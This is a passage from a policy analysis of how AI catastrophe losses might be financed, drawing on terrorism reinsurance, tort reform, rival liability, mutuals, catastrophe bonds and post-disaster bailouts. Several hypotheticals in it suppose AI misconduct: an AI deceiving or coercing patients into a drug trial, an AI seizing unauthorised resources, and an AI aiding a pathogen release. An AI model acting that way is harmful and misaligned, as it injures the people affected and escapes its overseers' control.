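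The Treasury has never paid a claim under the Act, because no Treasury Secretary has certified an attack, but the Act has had a more visible effect on what firms buy. The share of policies that included terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to about 60 percent in 2006. In 2025 it was 76 percent, excluding workers' compensation policies, which must include terrorism cover under state law. About 31 percent of policies, measured by premium, include the cover free. When insurers charge for it, it adds an average of 2 to 3 percent to the premium.

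Large property owners buy less terrorism cover than the number of policies suggests. The share of insured property, by value, that has terrorism cover fell from 75 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2025. The Federal Insurance Office cannot tell whether owners have decided against it or whether wider changes in the market explain the fall.

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, expects that insurers would limit terrorism cover or leave some markets if the programme ended. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism represents property owners, banks and energy companies that buy the insurance. Its *Business Coalition Submits Comments to Treasury on TRIA Effectiveness Review* (2026) reports that when earlier renewals ran late, members received policies whose terrorism cover would have ended on the day TRIA expired. These clauses are strong evidence because insurers wrote them to protect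 themselves, not to influence Congress.

In 2025, some insurers sold 3,865 terrorism policies without federal support for $212 million, compared with about $4.7 billion in premiums for cover inside the programme. Without the programme, a private market would probably survive, but nobody can tell how large it would be. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* calls the market's likely reaction unclear and predicts at least some instability.

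### The subsidy objection

The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, although they earned about $64 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has weakened care, and CSIS prefers the nuclear model partly for this reason. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that in June 2005 the Treasury advised Congress not to renew the Act in its existing form, arguing that this would crowd out private insurers' efforts to build capacity.

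Defenders reply that private capital came back. Treasury estimates put private reinsurance for terrorism at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. In 2023 insurers reported buying $76.6 billion of it, and the amount has changed little since. Limiting an insurer's possible loss makes private reinsurance easier to arrange. The insurer in the example knows that a $5 billion loss would cost it $1.32 billion, so it can decide how much capital to hold and ask reinsurers to cover a known amount. Most private terrorism reinsurance now covers the 20 percent that insurers owe above their deductibles.

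Congress also made the programme less generous as the market recovered. It introduced a trigger of $50 million for 2006 and raised it in steps to $200 million by 2020. The Federal Insurance Office saw no disruption as the burden moved to private firms. Private reinsurers would probably not have expanded so much if public money had replaced private money.

The growth figures overstate the programme's success, however. The early estimates measured how much reinsurance the market could supply, while the later figure is the total of the limits on every insurer's contracts, which no single attack would exhaust. Reinsurers' total capital for all kinds of risk also grew by nearly 85 percent between 2014 and 2025, and they faced no second attack on the scale of September 11. The record is good evidence that a backstop need not crowd out private cover, but weaker evidence that the backstop caused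 the recovery.

Reinsurers still offer little cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological terrorism, which the Federal Insurance Office considers the greatest threat of catastrophic loss to the industry. An AI system that helped someone release a pathogen would cause this kind of loss. TRIA's history therefore gives more reason to expect private cover for a costly software failure than for a biological attack.

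### Britain charges for its guarantee

A government can answer much of the subsidy objection by charging a fee. The Provisional Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in British commercial property. In 1993, insurers and the government created Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures its member insurers. Members collect premiums from customers who want terrorism cover and pass part of the premiums and the risk to Pool Re.

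HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, backs Pool Re with an unlimited loan facility. Its *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025) sets out the current terms (retrocession is reinsurance for a reinsurer). Pool Re pays for the guarantee every year and has paid £2.37 billion so far, according to its 2025–26 annual report (Pool Re, 2026). HM Treasury holds that money to Pool Re's credit, so part of the fee works like a deposit against future claims.

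The table shows what would pay for an attack before any public loan, as of March 2026.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Member insurers' retentions | £0.45 billion |
| Pool Re's investment fund | £7.44 billion |
| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| Past fees held by HM Treasury | £2.37 billion |
| Total | £13.1 billion |

Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified attacks since 1993 and has never drawn on its government guarantee. The fee for that guarantee has evidently not kept private capital away. Members have taken on more of the risk, with their combined retentions rising from £275 million before April 2025 to £536 million a year later. Artemis, a news service for the reinsurance market, counts 65 international reinsurers in the private layer. Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re’s retro overhaul pays off with 14% rate cut* reports that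 Pool Re paid 14 percent less, adjusted for risk, when it renewed that layer in 2026.

The British scheme has done less well at reaching small firms. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer estimates that about 95 percent of small and medium-sized businesses have no terrorism insurance, because standard policies leave it out and many owners do not realise this. Since April 2026 Pool Re has given members a discount if they include the cover as standard. This suggests that a guarantee for AI losses would do little for small businesses unless insurers also had to offer the cover or include it by default.

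Pool Re extended its cover to physical damage from cyber terrorism in 2018, and its private reinsurers now also cover damage caused by remote digital interference. Pool Re could therefore cover the loss if terrorists used an AI system to sabotage a chemical plant. It would not cover the loss if a faulty model accidentally destroyed a bank's records, both because nobody intended the harm and because the damage would not be physical.

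### What an AI version would have to change

TRIA has the same limit, since it covers only acts meant to coerce the public or the government. An AI version would have to cover accidents, which would greatly expand the government's commitment. It would also change the incentives, because the companies that build and use a model can make its failure more or less likely, while the owner of an office tower can do little about whether terrorists attack.

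Lawmakers would also need to include more kinds of liability insurance in a backstop for AI. TRIA covers general and product liability but excludes professional liability insurance, which pays when a doctor, lawyer or consultant gives harmful advice. Many claims over AI errors would fall under that coverage. TRIA counts losses by calendar year, but liability claims can take years to appear, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a claim belongs to the year the model failed or the year the victim sued.

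The hardest part of adapting terrorism reinsurance to AI is dealing with developers that have little insurance. Requiring insurers to offer AI cover on the same terms as the rest of a policy would still limit a developer's cover to its ordinary limits, which fall far short of a $100 billion accident. Terrorism insurance avoids this problem because victims claim on their own policies instead of recovering from the attackers. An AI program could do the same by reinsuring the policies of businesses harmed by AI failures.

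If the victims' own policies covered half of the harm in the $100 billion accident, insurers would pay them $50 billion, even though the developer could pay only $20 billion. A reinsurance law should let the insurers then sue the developer for what they had paid, so that the party at fault does not escape liability. But TRIA covers only commercial policies, and a scheme that copied it would not pay injured people who had no policy of their own. They would still have to sue the developer, competing with the insurers for its $20 billion.

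TRIA's deductible would also fit AI badly. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. TRIA covers captives, but they usually collect little in premiums, so their deductibles are small. If a developer's captive earned $100 million in premiums and sold its parent a $10 billion policy, its deductible would be $20 million. After a $10 billion loss, the Treasury would pay almost $8 billion. A deductible based on the amount of cover sold would prevent this.

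The same rule would set the deductible too high for a large general insurer. One with $20 billion of relevant premium would have to lose $4 billion before the Treasury paid anything, even if AI cover were a tiny part of its business. The Federal Insurance Office found a similar problem when it modelled a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system, the closest tested parallel to the failure of a shared AI model. Losses would pass the $200 million trigger in an event expected once every 50 to 100 years, but some insurers with large deductibles might recover nothing.

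The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute, argues in comments to the Treasury that cyber losses need a separate federal programme, even though insurers still sell cyber cover. TRIA, by contrast, restored terrorism cover that insurers had stopped selling. Because a failure in shared software could affect many policyholders at once, cyber insurers have to hold more capital for each policy and charge more. Reinsurers cannot spread that risk either, because their other clients' customers use the same software. The proposed programme would have a trigger based on total losses, set retentions, a cap and later recovery from the industry.

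AI insurance has problems with both exclusions and accumulation risk. An AI programme would need to require insurers to offer cover, as TRIA does, to deal with the exclusions. To deal with accumulation risk, it would also need a deductible based only on an insurer's AI business, so that the insurer could tell in advance how much a single model failure might cost it.

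## The case for leaving the losses with the AI industry

The nuclear and terrorism models are both based on the assumption that private money would run out. Some legal scholars expect insurers to supply more money than the pessimists think. Others would change the law so that developers, their rivals or investors pay more before the state pays anything. Few of these scholars rule out a public layer, but the state would have to cover much less if their proposals worked.

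### Waiting for an insurance market

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing liability policies already cover AI harms without mentioning them. They expect insurers to add policies that name the AI losses covered, as insurers did for cyber losses. Cyber insurance began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey want courts to consider each kind of AI harm separately, so that doubts about insuring one kind do not shape the law for the rest.

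Silent cover has become less dependable since Sharkey and Abraham first posted the essay in November 2025, because insurers can now use the standard AI exclusions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some AI losses, exclude others, and may have to pay for others under older policies. This variation supports the advice to consider each kind of harm separately.

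The cyber comparison is better evidence about everyday claims than about disasters. The cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and insurers never built the means to verify their customers' safeguards. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing in Lawfare, doubt for similar reasons that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) adds that most cyber policies still have small limits or exclude some kinds of cyber catastrophe, although customers want more cover.

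Trout also estimates that the most cover one company in any industry could assemble from several policies is $20 billion. Single policies for airlines and nuclear operators reach the low billions. Trout and colleagues think AI policies could reach the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on incident data, catastrophe models and standards. Even if the market did far better than that, and the developer in the $100 billion accident could buy $20 billion of cover on top of the $20 billion it can already pay, victims would still be $60 billion short. Abraham and Sharkey could therefore be right about the great majority of AI claims while the largest losses remained uninsured.

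### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is most concerned with accidents that no insurer could cover. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that even unlimited liability would do too little to prevent them, because developers could not pay the full damages.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) summarises Weil's proposal to collect the money before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals a danger that could also cause a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. If training and releasing that system had also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer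 would owe one-millionth of the monetary value assigned to human extinction, spread across the lawsuits over related harms.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the amount one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the harm too large to collect damages for, multiplied by its probability, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer could have expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

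Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing the $100 billion accident, and the developer could pay only $20 billion. N is 1 percent of the other $80 billion, or $800 million. Suppose the model also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that does $400 million of harm. CT is then $40 million, and N is 20 times CT. If the smaller accident happens and EP equals EA, a patient who lost $2 million would receive $40 million in punitive damages, and all the victims together would receive $8 billion. The developer had a 10 percent chance of owing that amount, so its expected cost is $800 million, equal to the expected harm it could otherwise ignore.

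The calculation works only if juries divide by the expected harm. Weil suggests they could instead estimate the harm the system actually did, which in the example is $400 million rather than $40 million. Punitive damages would then total $800 million, and their average cost to the developer would be $80 million, a tenth of what the theory requires.

The awards under the formula also grow as the smaller accident becomes less likely, until the developer cannot pay them either. The table holds N at $800 million and leaves out ordinary compensation.

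| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages if it happens | Most the developer could pay | Average cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $800 million |
| 10 percent | $8 billion | $8 billion | $800 million |
| 1 percent | $80 billion | $20 billion | $200 million |

In this example, the method starts to fail when the chance of a smaller accident drops below 4 percent. Weil acknowledged in a reply to readers that his framework would not work well if near-misses were rare or if developers expected them to be. He also acknowledged that developers might learn to prevent the small, revealing accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, which is why the formula gives so much weight to EP. As a further safeguard, he would require developers to buy more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

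American law would have to change. At present most victims must prove that the developer was careless by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not releasing the model does not count as one. Weil would drop this requirement for some AI harms by applying strict liability, as courts already do for abnormally dangerous activities. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a similar model bill for catastrophic harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability would pay for losses that people have already insured, and could raise their total insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth. This objection is serious for everyday injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because ordinary policies cover so little of the loss.

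The other change concerns punitive damages, which normally require malice or recklessness. Trout objects mostly to this part of Weil's plan, arguing that nobody has used punitive damages in this way, that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that courts would have to change the rules for all injury cases, not only those involving AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that state courts have the power to make the change and that legislatures could make it too. His reply addresses the lack of precedent but not due process, which limits both courts and legislatures. In the example, victims would receive 20 times their losses because of a disaster that never happened.

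Trout also doubts that courts could find enough smaller accidents that track the catastrophic risk, or estimate the connection consistently across cases. Weil would have experts test how likely a model is to be capable of causing a particular disaster, and how likely it would be to do so if it were. He points out that governing AI by other means also requires estimating these risks. Trout's own proposal, a government indemnity with fees based on a survey of experts, does. However, his survey would produce one set of estimates a year for every developer, while separate juries could reach very different answers about the same model.

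Finally, Trout objects that developers would learn too little from punitive damages about what to fix, and so might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. This risk is greatest where accidents are rare and awards are enormous, because winning one case could then save a developer billions of dollars.

### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states do something similar for insurance, where guaranty associations take over claims when an insurer becomes insolvent. The retrospective premiums that nuclear operators owe after an accident are capped at a fixed sum per reactor, but Friedman's proposal would make the other developers cover the whole shortfall.

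Friedman wants developers to have a financial reason to watch one another. He also expects them to share research on keeping models under control, which a company has little reason to fund alone because competitors can copy the results. Each firm's share of the bill would depend on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. But these mostly measure a company's size and resources, so a developer that made its models safer without shrinking would owe as much as before.

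The table applies the scheme to three disasters. The developer at fault can pay $20 billion. Its five rivals contribute in proportion to what they can pay, which is $100 billion for each of two large technology companies and $10 billion for each of three smaller companies. Figures are rounded and in billions of dollars.

| Disaster | Developer at fault | Two large rivals | Three smaller rivals | Left unpaid |
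|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of harm | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| $100 billion of harm, and every developer can pay 80 percent less | 4 | 40 | 6 | 50 |
| $1 trillion of harm | 20 | 200 | 30 | 750 |

In the first case victims recover everything, with each large rival paying about $35 billion and each smaller one $3.5 billion. This depends on the large companies, because five small rivals could raise only $50 billion and victims would lose $30 billion. Trout reviewed company finances in 2025 and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion liability, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive one if investors put in more money.

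Investors might be least willing to put in new money after an AI disaster. Trout and colleagues report that since ChatGPT appeared, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off share sales, tighter credit and a regulatory crackdown. Under Friedman's scheme, investors would also know that any new money might go straight to victims of another company's accident. An 80 percent fall is an extreme assumption, especially for companies that earn most of their money outside AI, but it shows how the scheme could lose half its value just when victims needed it.

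In the third case, all six developers go bankrupt, including five that did nothing wrong, and three-quarters of the harm is still unpaid. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The six companies together could have paid less than 2 percent of that.

To limit moral hazard, Friedman prefers that rivals pay only after the developer at fault has exhausted its own resources. He recognises that bankruptcy could disrupt important safety work or let a less careful company buy the failed firm's technology. He would therefore consider letting payments start earlier in exceptional cases, perhaps as loans that the developer must repay. He also acknowledges that the scheme depends on the underlying law, because rivals have little reason to worry about one another's accidents if courts seldom hold developers liable.

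### Setting money aside

An industry mutual would avoid some of these problems by collecting money before an accident. Supporters point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear operators, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping the industry police itself. Because the mutual insures its members' own plants, not harm to the public, it is better evidence for the benefits of inspection by a mutual than for a mutual's ability to compensate victims.

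Trout doubts that liability for rivals' accidents would be enough to make developers form a mutual. American reactor owners became liable for one another's accidents in 1975, but they did not create a mutual until after Three Mile Island in 1979. He would require the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including infrastructure failures and biological attacks, and would not let them use captive insurers to meet the requirement. If they did not form a mutual, regulators could make insurers provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association. That would cost more than a mutual, and Trout expects it to do less to prevent accidents.

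A mutual would take many years to build a large fund. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for yearly premiums of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At 10 percent, six developers with $2 billion policies would pay $1.2 billion a year in total. Before expenses and investment income, they would need more than eight years without a claim to save $10 billion. A mutual should charge less, but its fund would then grow more slowly. Trout and colleagues expect mutuals to work with reinsurers but not to get most of their capacity from them.

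Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that each developer set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay investors yearly interest. If a specified AI disaster occurred, the money would be used to pay for the harm.

The contract has to define what triggers payment. It could pay after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay automatically after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a set amount of resources, but it is hard to know in advance which events would signal a catastrophe. Or it could pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, which avoids arguments over which company was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil would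 offset that by charging safer developers a lower coupon, based on an independent index of their safety practices.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, for a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. With government mandates and more confident investors, Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is a sixteenth of the $80 billion missing in the example. At the same coupon, bonds for the full $80 billion would cost the industry $8 billion to $11 billion a year.

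Catastrophe bonds are an expensive form of cover because the full amount of each bond must be held in a trust, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to support many policies, since its customers seldom all claim together. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI disaster would probably hit AI bonds and technology shares together. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

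They also argue that weak demand would be useful information, since it would suggest that the risk is greater than developers or regulators assume. Trout and colleagues are less hopeful, because investors know much less than developers do and would still need someone to assess the danger. The clearest advantage of bonds is that the money would still be there after a crash. In the second case in the table, half of the industry's promises could fail, but safe assets in a trust or a mutual's reserves would keep most of their value.

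### Beyond what the industry can pay

Several of these proposals would do more to prevent a disaster than to compensate its victims. Punitive damages go to people hurt in the earlier, smaller accident. If the developer in the example paid them $8 billion and a later model caused the $100 billion accident, the victims of that accident could collect at most $12 billion instead of $20 billion, unless the company had rebuilt its finances. Compulsory insurance and bonds would give the later victims a definite but small sum. Shared residual liability would compensate them the most, if the other developers were still solvent.

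None of these schemes provides for further payment once private money runs out. Victims whose own insurance did not cover the loss would have to claim as creditors of one or more bankrupt companies. Supporters can fairly reply that a public scheme could not cover some disasters either. Trout, who favours a government indemnity, notes that governments themselves could not pay the damages from a catastrophe that threatened human existence. For those disasters, spending on prevention is more useful than promising compensation.

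A national government could still cover many losses that would bankrupt the industry, including the $750 billion left unpaid in the table. For harm above the insurable limit, Weil now suggests both shared liability among developers and a public backstop. He points to TRIA as a model but thinks Congress could change the program's $100 billion limit to suit the danger.

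## What happens after a disaster if no backstop exists

The proposals to make developers, rivals and investors pay more only cover losses until private money runs out. A government that has promised nothing can still decide to pay after a disaster, and Trout argues that governments "cannot credibly commit" to refuse. If he is right, taxpayers already carry some of the risk of an extreme AI loss, and a legislature can only choose whether to plan the payment or improvise it. Past disasters partly support him. Governments have usually paid something, but often much less than the full loss and often to companies instead of the people harmed.

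### Why a refusal is hard to believe

Most governments would pay after an AI disaster even if they had promised not to, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. Suppose Congress announced today that it would never spend public money on an AI disaster. Once one had happened, refusing to pay could no longer prevent it, and hospitals, employers and families would need money at once. Refusing would still discourage carelessness in the future, but that benefit would be distant and uncertain, while the suffering would be immediate and visible. Developers and businesses can foresee this, so they would doubt the announcement from the day Congress made it. If they believed it, it might persuade developers to take more care and businesses to buy more insurance.

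Without a formal backstop, the result is an implicit one, in which people expect public money after a disaster even though no law promises it. Any carelessness this expectation encourages is called charity hazard. Trout also complains that governments often charge nothing for this protection.

Victims' need after a disaster does not guarantee that the government will compensate them. Congress set up a generous fund for families bereaved by the September 11 attacks, but it had created nothing comparable for those who lost relatives in the Oklahoma City bombing six years earlier.

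It also matters who receives the money. If the government paid victims the $80 billion that the developer in the $100 billion accident could not, the developer's owners would still lose everything. The prospect of that relief gives them no new reason to be careless, although it might lead businesses that use AI to skip insurance. A rescue that kept the developer itself alive would weaken its owners' incentives directly. Their average yearly loss from the accident is:

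p × A × (1 − r × k)

Here p is the yearly chance of the accident, A is what the owners stand to lose, r is the chance of a rescue, and k is the share of their stake that a rescue would let them keep. With a 1 percent chance of the accident and $20 billion at stake, owners who expect no rescue face an average loss of $200 million a year. If they expect a 50 percent chance of a rescue that would let them keep half their stake, the average loss falls to $150 million a year.

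Trout thinks charity hazard can arise in frontier AI only if possible disasters are large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to the economy or national security to let it collapse. He considers the first condition met as long as nobody can rule out AI-assisted biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is becoming more likely because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital. But the second condition matters only for a corporate rescue, since a government might consider a developer replaceable and still feel obliged to help the people the developer had injured.

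Government help can also be less visible than a bailout. Trout counts as help the emergency services that contain the damage, which the company at fault would otherwise have to finance, and favourable loans or contracts that help an industry recover.

He concedes that a public backlash would weaken the argument. If voters reacted to an AI disaster by demanding that the government restrain the industry, a rescue would be less likely, and he regards the two outcomes as mutually exclusive "to an extent". Both happened in Japan after the Fukushima disaster. The government kept nearly all the country's reactors shut for years, but it also used public money to keep the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, in business so that it could keep compensating victims. In 2012 the state took majority control of the company. Public anger probably helped make the rescue harsh for shareholders.

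### What victims would recover in bankruptcy

If Congress did nothing, the developer in the example would probably file for bankruptcy. Under American law, the filing halts lawsuits against the company and brings nearly all claims before one court. Lenders with collateral, such as chips or data centres, are paid first from its value. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, along with certain wages and taxes. General creditors then share whatever remains in proportion to what the company owes them. Accident victims are usually in this group, along with suppliers and ordinary bondholders.

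If the whole $20 billion went to people with $100 billion of claims, each would recover 20 cents on the dollar. The table shows how quickly that share falls when other creditors also have claims on the money. The debts are hypothetical, and the figures leave out legal costs.

| Other creditors | Left for general creditors | Total general claims | Paid to a victim owed $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
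| None | $20 billion | $100 billion | $400,000 |
| Lenders with $5 billion secured on chips and data centres | $15 billion | $100 billion | $300,000 |
| The same lenders, and suppliers with $100 billion of claims | $15 billion | $200 billion | $150,000 |

If a disaster bankrupted an AI developer, its suppliers' claims could rival the victims' claims, because AI developers have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. By late 2025 OpenAI had signed $1.1 trillion of agreements with chipmakers and cloud companies, according to Quartz. A bankrupt company can abandon such contracts, but the supplier then has a claim for its losses. Suppliers would recover much of the money by selling the capacity to someone else, so their claims would be far below the headline value of the contracts.

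The $20 billion might also shrink, because a developer's value lies largely in its models, customers and researchers. After a disaster, the models could lose value and the customers and researchers could leave. Liability insurance is safer for victims, because courts usually reserve the payout for the people the policy was meant to compensate. A policy of $300 million, the limit OpenAI reportedly secured, would add a third of a cent for each dollar of harm.

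Two earlier bankruptcies show how much outcomes can vary. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos manufacturer, filed in 1982, and the trust that took over its victims' claims began work only in 1988. So many more people fell ill that the trust later paid only about 5 percent of the scheduled value of each claim. The Californian utility PG&E filed in 2019 after its equipment had started deadly wildfires. Its victims' trust was nominally worth $13.5 billion, but half of that came as PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended on the company's stock price. By 2024 the trust was paying 70 percent of approved claims. PG&E's victims did far better because the company had a regulated business that customers could not leave, whereas an AI developer's customers could leave within days.

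### How governments have improvised

Legislators would face strong pressure to act if they expected bankruptcy to pay victims 20 cents or less on the dollar. In the four cases below, help came within weeks, but to very different people.

| Case | Who received the money | Time to the main promise | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 Victim Compensation Fund | Injured people and bereaved families | 11 days | Federal taxpayers |
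| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Businesses and workers on the Gulf coast | 8 weeks | BP |
| American bank rescues, 2008 | Banks, the insurer AIG and their creditors | 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed | Taxpayers at first, then mostly the rescued firms |
| Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack, 2025 | The company, as a loan | About 4 weeks | The company, unless it defaults |

The September 11 fund comes closest to full compensation. It paid about $7 billion for roughly 2,900 deaths and 2,700 injuries, and the average award for a death was about $2 million. Families had to give up the right to sue the airlines, and 97 percent of those eligible accepted. The same law also protected the airlines by limiting their liability to their insurance and giving them $5 billion in cash and access to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

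The improvised rules of the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had odd effects. The fund deducted life insurance from its awards, so a family with life insurance received less public money than an uninsured family with the same loss. Congress closed the fund before many rescue workers had fallen ill from the dust, then reopened it in 2011 with a fixed budget that ran short. In 2019 the fund's administrator cut pending awards by half and later ones by 70 percent, until Congress voted enough money for decades to come.

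After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, BP paid nearly all the costs. Federal law capped its liability for economic damage at $75 million, but BP gave up that protection and, under pressure from the White House, agreed to set aside $20 billion. An independent claims office paid more than $6 billion to over 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months. Trout, who looked briefly at the case, concludes that public charity was quite limited, although BP relied on federal emergency services and funds, which it later repaid. The spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. An AI developer worth $20 billion could not have made the same promise, so although the case shows that governments can make a rich company pay, it gives little guidance about what happens when the company responsible cannot cover the damage.

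In the 2008 financial crisis, speed mattered most. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and Congress authorised $700 billion for the wider rescue 18 days after the filing. The Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion. Support for AIG peaked at about $182 billion, and the government recovered that with a profit too. The government took roughly four-fifths of AIG from its shareholders, while the banks that had bought AIG's protection against bad mortgages were paid in full.

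That difference affects how much the prospect of a rescue would make an AI developer less careful. If its owners expected to keep only a fifth of their stake, an even chance of rescue would lower their average yearly loss from $200 million to $180 million. But lenders who expected to get everything back would have little reason to ask whether the developer's business was dangerous. Charity hazard may therefore affect a developer mainly through cheap credit.

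Among disasters that had no backstop, the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover seems most similar to a failure of shared AI software. Hackers stopped the carmaker's production for about five weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that classifies cyber incidents, estimated the loss at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations. The company reportedly had no cyber insurance. The government guaranteed a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion, repayable over five years, and expected the company to use the money to support its suppliers. The loan gave the carmaker time but did not cover anyone's losses, and the suppliers had no claim to public money.

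These cases suggest how Congress might treat the $100 billion accident. Suppose $10 billion of the harm were death and injury and $90 billion were business losses. If Congress copied the September 11 fund and applicants gave up their claims against the developer, taxpayers would pay $10 billion, an eighth of the $80 billion gap. Businesses would share the developer's $20 billion, recovering about 22 cents on the dollar, and they or their insurers would bear the other $70 billion. In an AI-assisted biological attack, most of the harm would be death and injury, and the public bill could be many times larger.

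Without a backstop, the government would therefore still spend money after a disaster, though not necessarily the full $80 billion. Whoever held power at the time would decide the amount and the recipients. A planned scheme could also act sooner, as the nuclear insurers did when they paid evacuated families after Three Mile Island.

### Guaranteeing losses and guaranteeing loans

Since late 2025, "backstop" has also referred to a government guarantee of the money that AI companies borrow to build data centres. Unlike a backstop for losses, which pays when a model harms people, a financing backstop pays lenders when a company cannot repay its debts. That could happen just because customers bought less AI than the company expected. A guarantee that cut the interest rate on $50 billion of debt by one percentage point would save the borrower $500 million a year, whether or not a disaster happened.

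The two could even conflict. If the government had guaranteed the developer's loans before the $100 billion accident, lenders would recover all they were owed. The government would then normally take over their claims in the bankruptcy and compete with the victims for the remaining $20 billion.

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it did nuclear plants. Altman predicted that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort", an implicit backstop for losses, but he did not expect or want it to write the policies (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler).

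At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal loan guarantee that would make it cheaper to finance chips and let the company borrow more. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to Common Dreams. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", Quartz reported in *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

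The next day, Altman denied in a long post that OpenAI had or wanted guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. He said his remark to Cowen was about catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and he did not withdraw it.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" because the country had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace any that failed. Administration officials told reporters that a financial backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Sacks's reasoning is persuasive when one company fails through bad management, but weaker when a disaster frightens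 customers and investors away from all five at once. Later that month he said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, then clarified that he still opposed bailouts (Jain, in *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*). Fear of a recession makes it hard for a government to keep refusing a bailout.

Neither denial covered ordinary subsidies. Nine days before Friar's remarks, OpenAI had sent the White House a letter asking for a wider manufacturing tax credit and proposing grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees for the AI industry (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suggested in a letter that OpenAI might be tying itself to the government and the economy so that officials would have to step in, and asked the administration whether it had planned any "explicit or implicit backstop"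 (Senate Banking Committee (2025)). Her evidence that this was deliberate was thin, since a company that expected no rescue would still welcome cheap loans. In January 2026 she wrote to the Treasury Secretary about AI companies' growing use of "complex and opaque debt markets" (Senate Banking Committee (2026)).

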